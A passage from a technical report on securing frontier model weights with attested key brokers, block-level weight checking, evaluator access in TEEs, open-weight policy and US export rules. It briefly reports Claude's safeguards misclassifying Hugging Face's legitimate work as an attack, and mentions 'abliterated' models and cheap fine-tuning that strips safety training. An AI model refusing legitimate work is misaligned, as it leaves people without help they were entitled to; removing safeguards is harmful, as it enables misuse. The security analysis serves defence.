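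Siddique told Help Net Security that WCM "protects the model from the customer". On present hardware, this claim is too strong if the customer is willing to open the machine, because a broker can't distinguish a processor's real signature from one made with a stolen attestation key. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Gururaj (2026) promotes Fortanix's competing product in *How Model Owners Can Deploy Closed-Weight Models Without Fearing IP Theft* and is similarly candid about side channels. There seems to be real demand for such products. Gururaj cites a Gartner survey in which 68% of organizations said model owners were reluctant to put proprietary models in customers' environments.

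### Models made from the protected model

A custody scheme that covers only the original weights is easy to bypass. If a customer fine-tunes the example model on its own records inside an approved TEE, the new model contains nearly everything of value in the old one. If the job then saves the new model in plaintext, or under a key that the customer holds, the customer has a copy that the scheme doesn't control.

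WCM's tests of derived models address this link between parent and child. Any scheme of this kind needs at least four rules:

- The fine-tuning job encrypts the new weights before they leave the TEE, under a key that the broker controls.
- The new manifest names 7c1e as the parent.
- Its conditions are at least as strict as the parent's, unless the original builder agrees to relax them.
- If the builder withdraws the parent, the broker stops releasing keys for the child too.

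The customer also has something to protect, because a fine-tuned model can reveal parts of the data it learned from. The customer may want the broker to require its approval, as well as the developer's, before releasing the key. This is simpler if the fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small file of changes that the customer can keep under its own key while the base model stays under the developer's. Each party then controls what it contributed, and the serving program needs both keys.

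### Which program receives the key

A broker that checks only what a virtual machine loaded at startup can end up releasing the key to anything running inside it. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger with Kubernetes, which many companies use to place programs on machines. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user.

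EnclaveX releases secrets to one application instead of the whole machine. It does this through a configuration service that runs in its own TEE:

1. The model's owner attests the service, then uploads a policy to it.
2. The virtual machine starts and sends reports on itself and its GPU. The service issues a signing key to a module in the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. It does this for only one machine with a given ID, so an operator can't start a second copy unnoticed.
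3. The module computes a digest of the running application, signs it and sends it to the service.
4. If the digest matches the policy, the service sends the decryption keys to the application.

The kernel's memory-dump functions are also turned off, so that the administrator can't use them to copy the application's memory. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200 GPU, Schambach and colleagues found no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine. Two of the four authors work at Scontain, which develops the software EnclaveX builds on.

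Running the broker in a TEE lets the model's owner check the broker's software before trusting it with a key, and prevents the host's administrators from reading the key from memory. A WCM custodian could presumably run in a TEE too. But the broker then depends on the same kind of hardware as the machines it checks. EnclaveX's threat model includes an attacker who probes the memory, and Chuang and colleagues have defeated Intel TDX that way. A broker that holds the keys to many models is a more attractive target than any one server, so it belongs in a guarded room, with its outer keys in an HSM.

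The cloud providers' key services can do part of this job. Amazon's can limit the use of a key to a Nitro Enclave (Amazon's own TEE) with a particular measurement, and it encrypts its reply to a public key in the enclave's attestation. This stops a relay in the same way as WCM's temporary key. However, the large providers' key services don't appear to accept Nvidia's verdict on a GPU directly as a condition of release. A developer who wants the GPU checked needs another program to read the verdict and then request the key. That program effectively decides whether the key is released, so it needs the same protection as a broker.

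### Who runs the broker

Whoever administers the broker can probably obtain the model key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the key-release authority a separate role, with no control over the host or the virtual machine by default. It also lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design doesn't protect against.

| Operator | Who could release the key improperly | Who could block its release |
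| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The developer's own administrators | The developer |
| Cloud provider | Provider staff who control the key service | The provider |
| Independent custodian | The custodian's administrators, unless a second key is necessary | The custodian |
| Customer, on its own premises | Anyone who can defeat the broker's HSM or TEE | The customer |

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider uploads the keys and their release policy to a key service on the customer's premises. This suits a site with no outside connection, but it gives the customer unlimited physical access to the device that holds the keys. The provider also can't withdraw a key if the customer ignores its messages.

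Control of the key broker's configuration matters as much as the broker's location, because anyone who can edit the configuration can change which machines get a key. In NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, which covers Kubernetes, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential computing software control it. A developer that wants protection from the platform operator shouldn't let the operator edit the configuration without a second signature. WCM's joint signature suits this case better.

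Running its own broker seems best for a developer that serves its weights from rented machines. This adds no new company that could leak the key, and the developer already has to trust its own administrators. A customer, especially a government, may object because the developer could switch off a model the customer depends on. An independent custodian in the customer's country would partly answer this objection, but it would be another organization that could release the key improperly. The developer would have to vet the custodian's staff and buildings as carefully as its own.

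### Renewing and withdrawing access

A broker can't take a key back once a machine has it. The broker can order the machine to stop, but a partner who wants to keep running the model could block the message. WCM therefore makes authorization expire unless the machine renews it at set intervals. If the authorization lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and erase its key, so a partner who blocks the network would lose the use of the model.

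At each renewal the broker can apply the latest policy. It can refuse a model version with weak safeguards, a program with a newly discovered flaw, a type of processor with a broken root seed, or a customer whose contract has ended. Renewal enforces authorization on models already in memory, which a check at loading time can't do. It doesn't stop a thief who has copied the weights or the key, because the thief can use them without a renewal.

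A shorter interval allows a quicker stop but makes the service less tolerant of outages. Suppose the example service runs on 200 machines and each one renews halfway through its authorization period.

| Authorization period | Longest use after withdrawal | Broker outage that every machine survives | Renewals per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2,400 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 400 |
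| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | About 17 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | Less than 1 |

The period should depend much more on how long the broker takes to repair than on its workload, since even 2,400 renewals an hour is less than one a second. If the team can reliably restore the broker within two hours, the period should be at least four hours. A developer that can't accept four more hours of use after withdrawing a model needs a second broker at another site, though this means protecting the outer keys in two places.

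A day is probably short enough for an ordinary commercial chatbot, but the limit should be minutes for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

The expiry works only if the approved software enforces it and has a reliable clock. The host often supplies a virtual machine's time, so a dishonest operator could slow the clock and make a one-hour authorization last a week. Some recent processors give protected virtual machines a clock that the host can't change. The Agentic AI Foundation article says that each deployment needs a suitable time source and has to connect the expiry to the program that answers requests. Otherwise the authorization could expire in one program while another kept serving the model.

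When the authorization lapses, the software has to erase the plaintext weights from CPU and GPU memory as well as the key. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server can answer requests without the key, which a well-designed program would have erased right after loading. The article warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that it has wiped the memory. A program can mark a key as deleted while its 32 bytes stay in memory until something else overwrites them.

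Shutting down the whole virtual machine is more dependable for the CPU's memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that shutting down a TEE destroys its keys, so whatever remains in memory is unreadable. An H100's own memory is unencrypted, so the GPU has to overwrite it. The signal that the wipe is finished is unprotected, and a dishonest host might be able to fake it.

### When the broker doesn't answer

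A new machine can't load the model without the broker, but a machine that already has the weights in memory could keep serving after its authorization expires. Allowing this keeps customers online during an outage, but it also gives a partner an easy way to defeat withdrawal of the authorization. The partner can cut the connection to the broker and claim that the network failed, because the machine can't distinguish a deliberate cut from a real failure.

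If machines stop when they can't renew, a broker failure that lasts longer than they can wait takes down all 100 groups and cuts off every customer. This makes the broker an obvious target for an attacker who wants to disrupt the service. The platform operator can already cause an outage by switching the machines off or blocking the network, and NVIDIA's design explicitly excludes denial of service from what confidential computing can prevent. But once the developer makes every machine depend on renewal, an outsider who can overload the broker can cause an outage too.

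Whether machines may keep running a model through an outage, after their authorization runs out, should depend on who controls them. A developer can allow this in its own building, because it can send someone to switch the machines off. A partner's or customer's machines should stop when the authorization runs out, even during a network failure. A hospital or a power company may reasonably refuse a model on those terms. The developer can offer such a customer a longer authorization period, agreed in advance and written into the signed policy, but must then accept that a withdrawn model may stay in use for that long.

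## Checking the weights as they are loaded

Once the broker has released the model key, the server starts reading the example model's terabyte of weights from disk. The attestation report that the broker accepted doesn't cover the weights, because the processor measured the firmware, the kernel and the loading program at start-up, before the weights were loaded. A server can therefore pass attestation and still load the wrong model.

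The disk is a weak point because the host controls it. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) assumes an attacker who can read and write a confidential virtual machine's storage. Esposito and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Full disk encryption for Confidential Computing guests*, point out that TEEs protect data in use but leave storage to the operating system inside the virtual machine. Authenticated encryption stops a host without the model key from altering a block, but an insider who has the key can still use it to encrypt a doctored model.

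### Between the check and the use

The obvious defence is to check the developer's signature when the weights arrive, as NVIDIA recommends for its public catalogue. Suppose the partner's server does this with the example model. A program takes about 17 minutes to read the whole file at 1 GB per second and confirm its digests. The serving software then opens the file by name and reads it again.

A dishonest host can replace the file between the two reads. It can also leave the file unchanged and return different data the second time, since the virtual machine receives only what the host sends. A small file might still be in the virtual machine's memory from the first read, but a terabyte of weights often won't fit.

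Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested the gap between checking weights and loading them, using a model of 0.6 billion parameters. When they swapped the weights before the check, the software rejected them in all 24 runs. When they swapped the weights after the check and the serving software reopened the file by name, all 180 outputs changed. When the loader kept the checked bytes in memory and passed them to the model, none of the 180 outputs changed.

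The swap worked because Li and colleagues had made the folder writable for the test. With a read-only image that the hardware had measured at start-up, both ways of loading gave identical outputs, and all 24 attempts to write to the image failed.

Keeping the checked bytes added little or no loading time in this experiment. The median was 6.2 seconds instead of 5.6, a difference that could be due to chance. But the base model was only about 400 MB. A machine loading the example model would need enough protected memory to hold its whole share of the weights, or it would have to check and load them piece by piece, with a trusted digest for each piece.

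### Comparing the options

| Method | When the check happens | Main weakness for the example model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature check after download | Once, before loading | The host can change the data afterwards |
| Weights built into the measured image | At start-up | The image is too large, and every model needs its own |
| Block checking | At every read from disk | Loading is slower |

If the weights are built into the image, the processor's measurement covers them. Li and colleagues did this with images that the machine holds in memory from start-up, one of which was about 680 MB. The example model is nearly 1,500 times larger than that image. Each fine-tuned variant would also need a new image and a new entry on the developer's list of expected measurements, even if no software had changed.

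With block checking, the measured part of the machine contains only the 32-byte root hash and the software that enforces it. This method seems the best choice for large models.

In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), a measured server computes a digest of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the attestation evidence. The developer has checked the server's code, so it can trust the digest. But the server needs the key to load encrypted weights, so the developer learns of a wrong model only after releasing the key. The server must also hash the bytes it will use, not a file it will open again.

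### How Modelwrap works

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in confidential virtual machines, describes a block-checking tool called Modelwrap. It relies on dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks disk reads against a Merkle tree. Android phones have checked their system software this way since 2013. For a public model, the process has six steps:

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific revision of the model, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums and puts them in a fixed layout.
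2. It packs them into a disk image with a read-only file system.
3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image and outputs the root hash.
4. The operator puts the root hash in a configuration file. The digest of that file goes into the kernel command line, the settings that Linux receives when it starts, and the processor measures the command line.
5. At start-up, the machine compares the configuration file with the measured digest and attaches the image as a read-only disk.
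6. Each time the serving program reads a block, dm-verity hashes it and follows the tree up to the root hash. If anything doesn't match, the program gets a read error instead of the data.

Tinfoil's original post puts the root hash directly in the command line, while its *Attestation architecture* uses a configuration file. Either way, the attestation report commits the machine to particular weights before it reads any of them, so a broker can refuse the key to a machine set up for the wrong model. The serving program needs no changes.

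Suppose the host alters one byte 60% of the way through the image. The server loads the first 600 GB normally and then stops with a read error. A failing drive causes the same error, so the operator can't tell from it whether anyone attacked the machine. The Linux kernel's *dm-verity* documentation says that an optional feature can repair damaged blocks from spare data, and that dm-verity checks the repaired blocks too.

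Other options weaken the protection. One logs bad blocks but still hands them to the program. Another checks each block only the first time the machine reads it, which saves work but reopens the gap between check and use, because the host can change a block after its first read. The developer should therefore confirm that both options are switched off in the measured configuration. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) fixes the hash method and block size in its own code rather than reading them from the image, which an attacker could have edited.

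The developer needs to record Modelwrap's root hash separately from the one already in the register. Modelwrap's hash covers a whole disk image, and the tool mixes the model's name and revision into every digest, so the same weights packed under another name get a different root hash.

Anyone can pack a public model themselves and compare root hashes. Tinfoil's *Model weights* describes numbered layouts that Tinfoil never changes, so that old packages stay reproducible. If the model is secret, customers can check that the root hash has not changed, but only someone with the plaintext weights can confirm which model it belongs to.

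Modelwrap can also encrypt the image, but its encryption method has no check values, so a host could scramble part of the image without causing a decryption error. dm-verity would detect the damage because it checks the decrypted data.

Linux offers similar protection for single files. The Linux kernel documentation page *fs-verity* describes a feature that makes a file read-only and checks every read against a hash tree for that file. This is convenient when weights share a disk with files that change. But the tree covers a file's contents, not its name, so the loading program also needs a trusted list of each file's expected digest.

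### What block checking costs

dm-verity usually divides the disk into blocks of 4,096 bytes. The example model's 10<sup>12</sup> bytes make 244,140,625 of them. A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so each 4,096-byte block of the tree holds 128 digests. Dividing by 128 and rounding up gives the size of each level.

| Level | Number of blocks | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 244,140,625 | 1 TB |
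| Tree, level 1 | 1,907,349 | 7.81 GB |
| Tree, level 2 | 14,902 | 61 MB |
| Tree, level 3 | 117 | 0.48 MB |
| Tree, level 4 | 1 | 4 KB |

The root hash is the digest of the single block at level 4. The tree is about 7.9 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights. Nearly all of this is level 1, which adds 32 bytes for every 4,096 bytes of weights, so the percentage is about the same for any large model.

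The tree with one-megabyte blocks described at the start of this report would need only about 64 MB. The smaller blocks take more storage but let a program read a few kilobytes without hashing a whole megabyte.

To check one block on its own, the kernel has to hash that block and one block from each of the tree's four levels. The kernel can reuse the tree blocks when a program reads the disk in order, because one block at level 1 covers 512 KB of weights. Loading the whole model therefore requires only about 0.8% more hashing than computing one digest of the file.

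Tinfoil's tests on three models of up to 554 GB also found a storage overhead of about 0.8%. Packing the largest took 13 minutes 25 seconds, so the example model would probably take about 24 minutes. When none of the data was already in memory, loading from a fast drive took about 80% longer with checking on. Once the weights were in GPU memory, block checking had no effect on speed.

Tinfoil ran these tests on its own product. The storage figure follows from arithmetic, but the loading time depends on the drive and processor, so a developer should measure it on its own machines. Assuming a server reads 5 GB per second without checking, the example model loads in 200 seconds, and an 80% increase raises that to six minutes. The extra time is trivial for a server that restarts once a week, but it matters more to a developer that starts extra machines whenever demand rises. Tinfoil expects Linux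 6.19 to reduce the delay somewhat, saying it improves checked reads by roughly 35%.

### Files that can run code

Block checking ensures that the server reads the approved file, but that file could still be dangerous to open. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, has long saved models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call other functions. If a malicious pickle file is opened inside a TEE, it could run an attacker's code where the model key and plaintext weights are held. By default, recent versions of PyTorch restrict which functions a file can call, which helps as long as the restriction has no flaws.

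A SafeTensors file contains no executable code. It starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the arrays' values. GGUF files also consist of data, though they can include a chat template, a short script that the serving software runs to format conversations.

A model folder can be unsafe even if its weights are stored in SafeTensors. Some models come with Python files that define an unusual architecture, and the loading library will run them if the operator allows it. A bug in the code that reads the SafeTensors header could also let an attacker use a malformed file to take control of the loading program.

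A developer with old pickle files should convert them on an isolated machine that holds no keys, then register the converted files as new entries. The serving software should refuse to load any pickle file.

### When the loaded model differs from the file

Serving software can change weights while loading them. It might read the 2 TB version of the example model and round every parameter to one byte, so that the model fits on fewer GPUs. The file passes every check, but the model in memory has no entry in the register, and nobody may have tested it.

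The developer can avoid this by compressing the model in advance and registering the result. If the software has to convert the weights at load time, the developer should include the conversion program and its settings in the measured configuration. Li and colleagues also checked the weights again after converting them into the arrays that the serving software uses. This second check works when the conversion only repackages the bytes. If it also rounds the weights, the bytes change, so the developer would need to run the same conversion on a trusted machine and record the digest of the result.

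Changing a setting can affect a model's output as much as changing a file. Li and colleagues loaded a genuine adapter with its strength set to zero, and in all 144 comparisons the output was the same as without the adapter. If a developer had put a model's safety training in an adapter, an operator could switch it off this way and every digest would still match. The measured configuration therefore has to fix the adapter's strength as well as its digest.

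Checking the model's outputs can catch some of these changes. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method that saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. Checking the fingerprint takes less time than producing the answer did, but it requires another copy of the plaintext weights, as do the reruns used to detect theft.

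### Loading across several machines

On H100s, each copy of the example model runs on two machines. If each machine loads half the weights, it reads and checks about 122 million blocks and skips the rest.

The two machines also have to load the same model. During an update, the broker may accept both the old version and the new one. If one machine restarts with the new version and its partner keeps the old one, each passes its own checks, but together they run a mixture that nobody trained. The machines should compare root hashes before answering requests. In Tinfoil's comparable check, the machine that routes requests attests each model server before forwarding anything to it.

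A developer may have one machine read the disk and send the weights to the others to reduce load on the storage. But dm-verity checks only the first machine's reads. The other machines should either check each block against the hash tree themselves or accept weights only from an attested machine over an encrypted connection that detects changes.

### Faults in GPU memory

After loading, the weights may stay for weeks in GPU memory, where dm-verity can't detect changes. The effect of an error depends on which bit changes. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.0078125 changes the value by less than 1%, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 2.7 × 10<sup>36</sup>. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), which simulated flipped bits in model parameters, warns of incoherent answers, drifts in meaning and abrupt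 failures.

Some faults are accidental. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) gives early figures for errors reported by H100s in a research cluster, including ten double-bit memory errors and five failures to replace damaged rows of memory. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated unreported faults on a production-class GPU and found that when bits flipped, more than one usually did. Standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a small group, but not two.

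Attackers can also cause memory faults. *GPUHammer* (2025) did so on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6 memory and reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused far more faults, flipping between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with error correction off. The flips included 387 double flips, which standard error correction can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it can miss.

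Lin and colleagues tested only one GPU with error correction on, and still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error made the GPU unusable until it was reset. They also used such errors to take control of the host computer. They therefore consider Nvidia's recommended defence, switching error correction on, insufficient.

The same attack caused no faults on the tested GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the type of memory used in the H100 and B200. This is reassuring for a frontier developer, though a different attack might work. The attacker also has to run programs on the GPU, so a developer that doesn't share its GPUs with other customers is much less exposed.

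A digest computed at start-up can't reveal later faults in the weights. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once and attaches that digest to every answer. If a bit in the weights flips on the second day, answers after that still carry the original digest.

Detecting such a fault requires checking the weights in memory again. *LM-Fix* (2025) does this with less than 1 KB of extra memory. It missed a small fraction of single-bit flips, mostly in the lowest bits, where they did not meaningfully affect the model's quality. This result may not apply to multi-bit faults, which seem to be more common.

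*AttestLLM* (2025) proposes checking a few layers at a time on users' devices. A TEE chooses the layers at random, so an attacker can't predict which ones to leave intact. The TEE stops the program if the response is late. Suppose someone has altered one of the example model's 100 layers and each round checks five. The chance of missing the change is 95% in one round but 0.6% after 100 rounds. A developer could use the same idea on its servers to find accidental faults, and reload the weights from the verified disk whenever a layer fails the check.

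## Deciding who may receive a copy

The checks described so far apply only after the developer has agreed to let somebody run the model. That agreement matters more than any single check, because a developer can tighten a policy later but can't recover a leaked copy. Each new recipient therefore needs its own decision, with a named approver, an entry in the register and an end date.

Many who request a copy of the weights need something less. A bank that must keep its data in the country, for example, may only need a server there. The developer should ask what the recipient couldn't do without the weights, then deliver the least that meets that need. The table lists recipients roughly in order of how much control the developer loses.

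| Recipient | What the developer delivers | What technology can enforce | What rests on a promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's other sites | Encrypted weights and keys for that site | Access approval, egress limits, approved software | Nothing outside the company |
| Partner clouds | Encrypted weights, with keys for attested machines | Approved software, listed machines, expiry | Who enters the building, prompt reports of break-ins |
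| Outside evaluators | Usually answers only, sometimes measurements from inside the model | Limits on queries and on what leaves the TEE | Silence about dangerous findings |
| Governments | Answers, or a copy on a government machine | The same as for a customer, if the agency agrees | Purpose of use, sharing with other agencies |
| Customers' own hardware | Encrypted weights on machines the customer holds | Approved software and expiry, against outsiders and honest staff | Not opening the machines, deletion at the end |
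| The public | Plaintext weights | Nothing after the download | Licence terms |

### The developer's other sites and partner clouds

A second site run by the developer needs no outside contract, but it may be in a country whose courts or police can demand access. Sending the weights there can also count as an export, even though they stay within the company.

With a partner cloud, the developer can control which machines get the key and what software they run. But the developer has no technical way to learn that the provider gave a new contractor a badge, or that the provider discovered a break-in last month and didn't report it. The contract has to cover staff access and the reporting of break-ins, and it should let the developer send inspectors.

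An outsider can't tell from the design principles that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published which of a developer's cloud providers could read its weights today. The developer could disclose this without helping a thief, for example by stating what share of its serving machines must pass attestation before they receive keys.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators usually don't receive a copy of the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

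McCann-Sayles and Verma write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) that laboratories sometimes give more privileged access to trusted organizations, such as the research group METR and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. They think fear of leaking the weights is the main reason laboratories don't do this more often. Even the size of the weights file can be a trade secret. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer could train its model on them.

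A trusted execution environment (TEE) can let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test to the developer. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the evaluator supplies an encrypted test, and both approve the program that will run. Each checks the machine's attestation before releasing its key, and the machine outputs only the agreed results. Three projects have tried versions of this.

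In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1, a family of models from Meta. They also want users to be able to verify later that the model they are talking to passed the audit. The prototype showed that the method was feasible, but it used weights that anyone can download. The largest Llama-3.1 has 405 billion parameters, well under half as many as the example model. The paper acknowledges that the method still depends on trusting the hardware's makers.

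Tinfoil and Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, went further in 2026 by recording a model's internal activity as well as its answers. They ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs and recorded its activity with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Protection slowed this work by 33–38%, compared with about 5–7% for ordinary serving.

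Most of the difference comes from the recording tool. It has to copy data out after each layer, so it turns off the shortcut that submits a whole step as one recorded instruction. Without that shortcut, the delay that protection adds to each instruction occurs hundreds of times per token.

| How the model ran | Without protection | With protection | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replayed instructions, no recording tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
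| Separate instructions, no recording tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Separate instructions, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

These timings seem to come from another model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma give GLM-5.1's figures separately, as 6.7% for the first row and 33.4% for the last. Turning off the shortcut slows the model far more than the protection does. It makes the unprotected model about 3.5 times slower, and adding protection brings the total to almost five times. That would be much too slow for a public service but is tolerable for a test that runs for a few days. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to recover some of the speed by turning the shortcut off only for the layers under study.

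The test left two risks open. First, traffic between the GPUs was unencrypted because the H200 is a Hopper chip. Second, recordings of a model's internal activity can reveal its weights. Suppose one step in the example model multiplies a list of 16,000 numbers by a 16,000 × 16,000 table of weights. An evaluator who records 16,000 suitably varied input lists and their exact outputs can, in principle, solve for every weight. At two bytes per number, those recordings take up only about 1 GB.

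The program in the TEE has to export summaries and limit how many an evaluator can collect. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals without exposing the raw weights, and controls on outgoing data that limit how much an evaluator could extract. Pour Demain's design includes similar controls.

The third project used a model whose weights were actually secret. In August 2026 Google announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and an organization called AVERI. They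 couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts or the model's responses.

The pilot is good evidence that a laboratory will agree to such a test, but Google risked less than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. The TEE ran in Google's own cloud, so the weights never left the company's control. The evaluators took the larger risk, because they were hiding their questions from the company that operated the machines. The pilot also covered only prompts and responses, on one of Google's lighter models. A harder test would run a laboratory's best model on somebody else's machines, with a tool such as vllm-lens attached.

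### Governments and customers with their own machines

A government can be an evaluator, a customer and a regulator at the same time, and it can use a copy it receives in one role for the others. The developer should therefore send a government's testers the same limited results that other evaluators receive, and decide separately on any request to use the model.

OpenAI has made that second decision at least once. In January 2025 it announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Most announcements about governments are less clear about the weights. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the US government had approved deployment of its Mythos 5 model to a group of organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. That describes who may use the model but not where its weights are.

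Contracts with governments are hard to enforce. An agency can classify what it does with a model, and the developer's inspectors may need clearances that the same government grants. A private customer is easier to sue, but few could pay damages equal to the value of a frontier model. Google has offered Gemini on customers' own hardware through Google Distributed Cloud since 2025, so at least one large laboratory considers the risk acceptable for some models. Anyone who holds the machine can eventually attack it physically, so the contract has to cover what the hardware can't prevent.

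Trusted recipients have leaked weights before. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the files on BitTorrent. Meta had screened the applicants, but it sent them unencrypted weights, so any one of them could leak the files. For illustration, suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 99.9% chance of keeping the files private. The chance of at least one leak would still have been 63%.

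In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model, according to Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Putting a different watermark in each recipient's copy can help identify the source of a leak, which may make recipients more careful, but it can't undo the leak. Encryption with attestation would have made this leak harder, since an ordinary recipient would never have held a readable file.

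### Releasing the weights to everyone

A developer that publishes weights can refuse someone a copy only before the first download. After that, it can't withhold a key or require a machine to attest before loading the weights. It can take down its own download page or change the licence for later versions, but existing copies keep working. An expiry date wouldn't help, because users run the model with their own software and can remove the check. Hosting sites could block the file by its digest, but anyone can change the digest by changing a single weight.

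In 2026 the industry argued publicly about when model weights should be released openly. Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but Anthropic didn't sign.

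The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". On security, they mainly argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and adapt. They also argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse them. That month's attack on Hugging Face supports both points. OpenAI's closed models carried it out, and CBS News reports that Hugging Face investigated it with open-weight models because Claude's safeguards had misclassified the company's work as an attack.

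The argument against releasing weights openly is that people can easily remove a model's safeguards. CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models whose weights someone has altered to stop them refusing requests, and found more than 8,000. The count probably includes many versions of the same models, but it shows that the practice is routine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that compromised a model's safety training with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

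Gomes points out that the same experiment worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. He concludes, correctly, that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness. But a company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data, close the account and withdraw the altered model, and nobody can do this for a model on someone else's computer.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter a few days later. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years.

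Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open one. Their positions are closer than the publicity suggested, because neither wants a ban and neither denies the risks. They disagree about what a developer should have to show before release. The answer probably differs by field. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, so wide access may well favour defenders there, but nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system that way. A developer considering release should base its decision on the most dangerous field.

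The pre-release test also has to be realistic. Refusals by the original model are very weak evidence that it is safe to release, because users will remove its safeguards. The developer should remove them itself, fine-tune the model on dangerous material as an attacker would, and test the result. It should also leave a safety margin, because fine-tuning methods will improve and the release can't be reversed.

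### What US export law requires

US export rules cover files as well as goods. Sending a controlled file abroad is an export, and so is sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, added a control on model weights under the classification 4E091. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Perkins Coie). By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the example model would exceed this threshold at about 17 trillion training tokens.

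A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. The rule had an exception for companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. It also set security conditions for storing weights in riskier places. Open weights needed no licence, and the rule put no new restrictions on access through an API, the interface customers use to send prompts to a model. The Bureau made the control this broad because a thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere immediately.

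Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it wouldn't enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, notes that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in the spring of 2026. GAO also found that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

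A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that it formally rescinded the old rule and removed the control on weights, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also reports the rescission. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions only chips and servers.

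The United States no longer has an export classification specifically for weights. Broader restrictions still apply, for example on supplying foreign military intelligence services, and the government can act against a single company with very little notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic couldn't screen out foreigners quickly enough, so it turned the models off for everyone.

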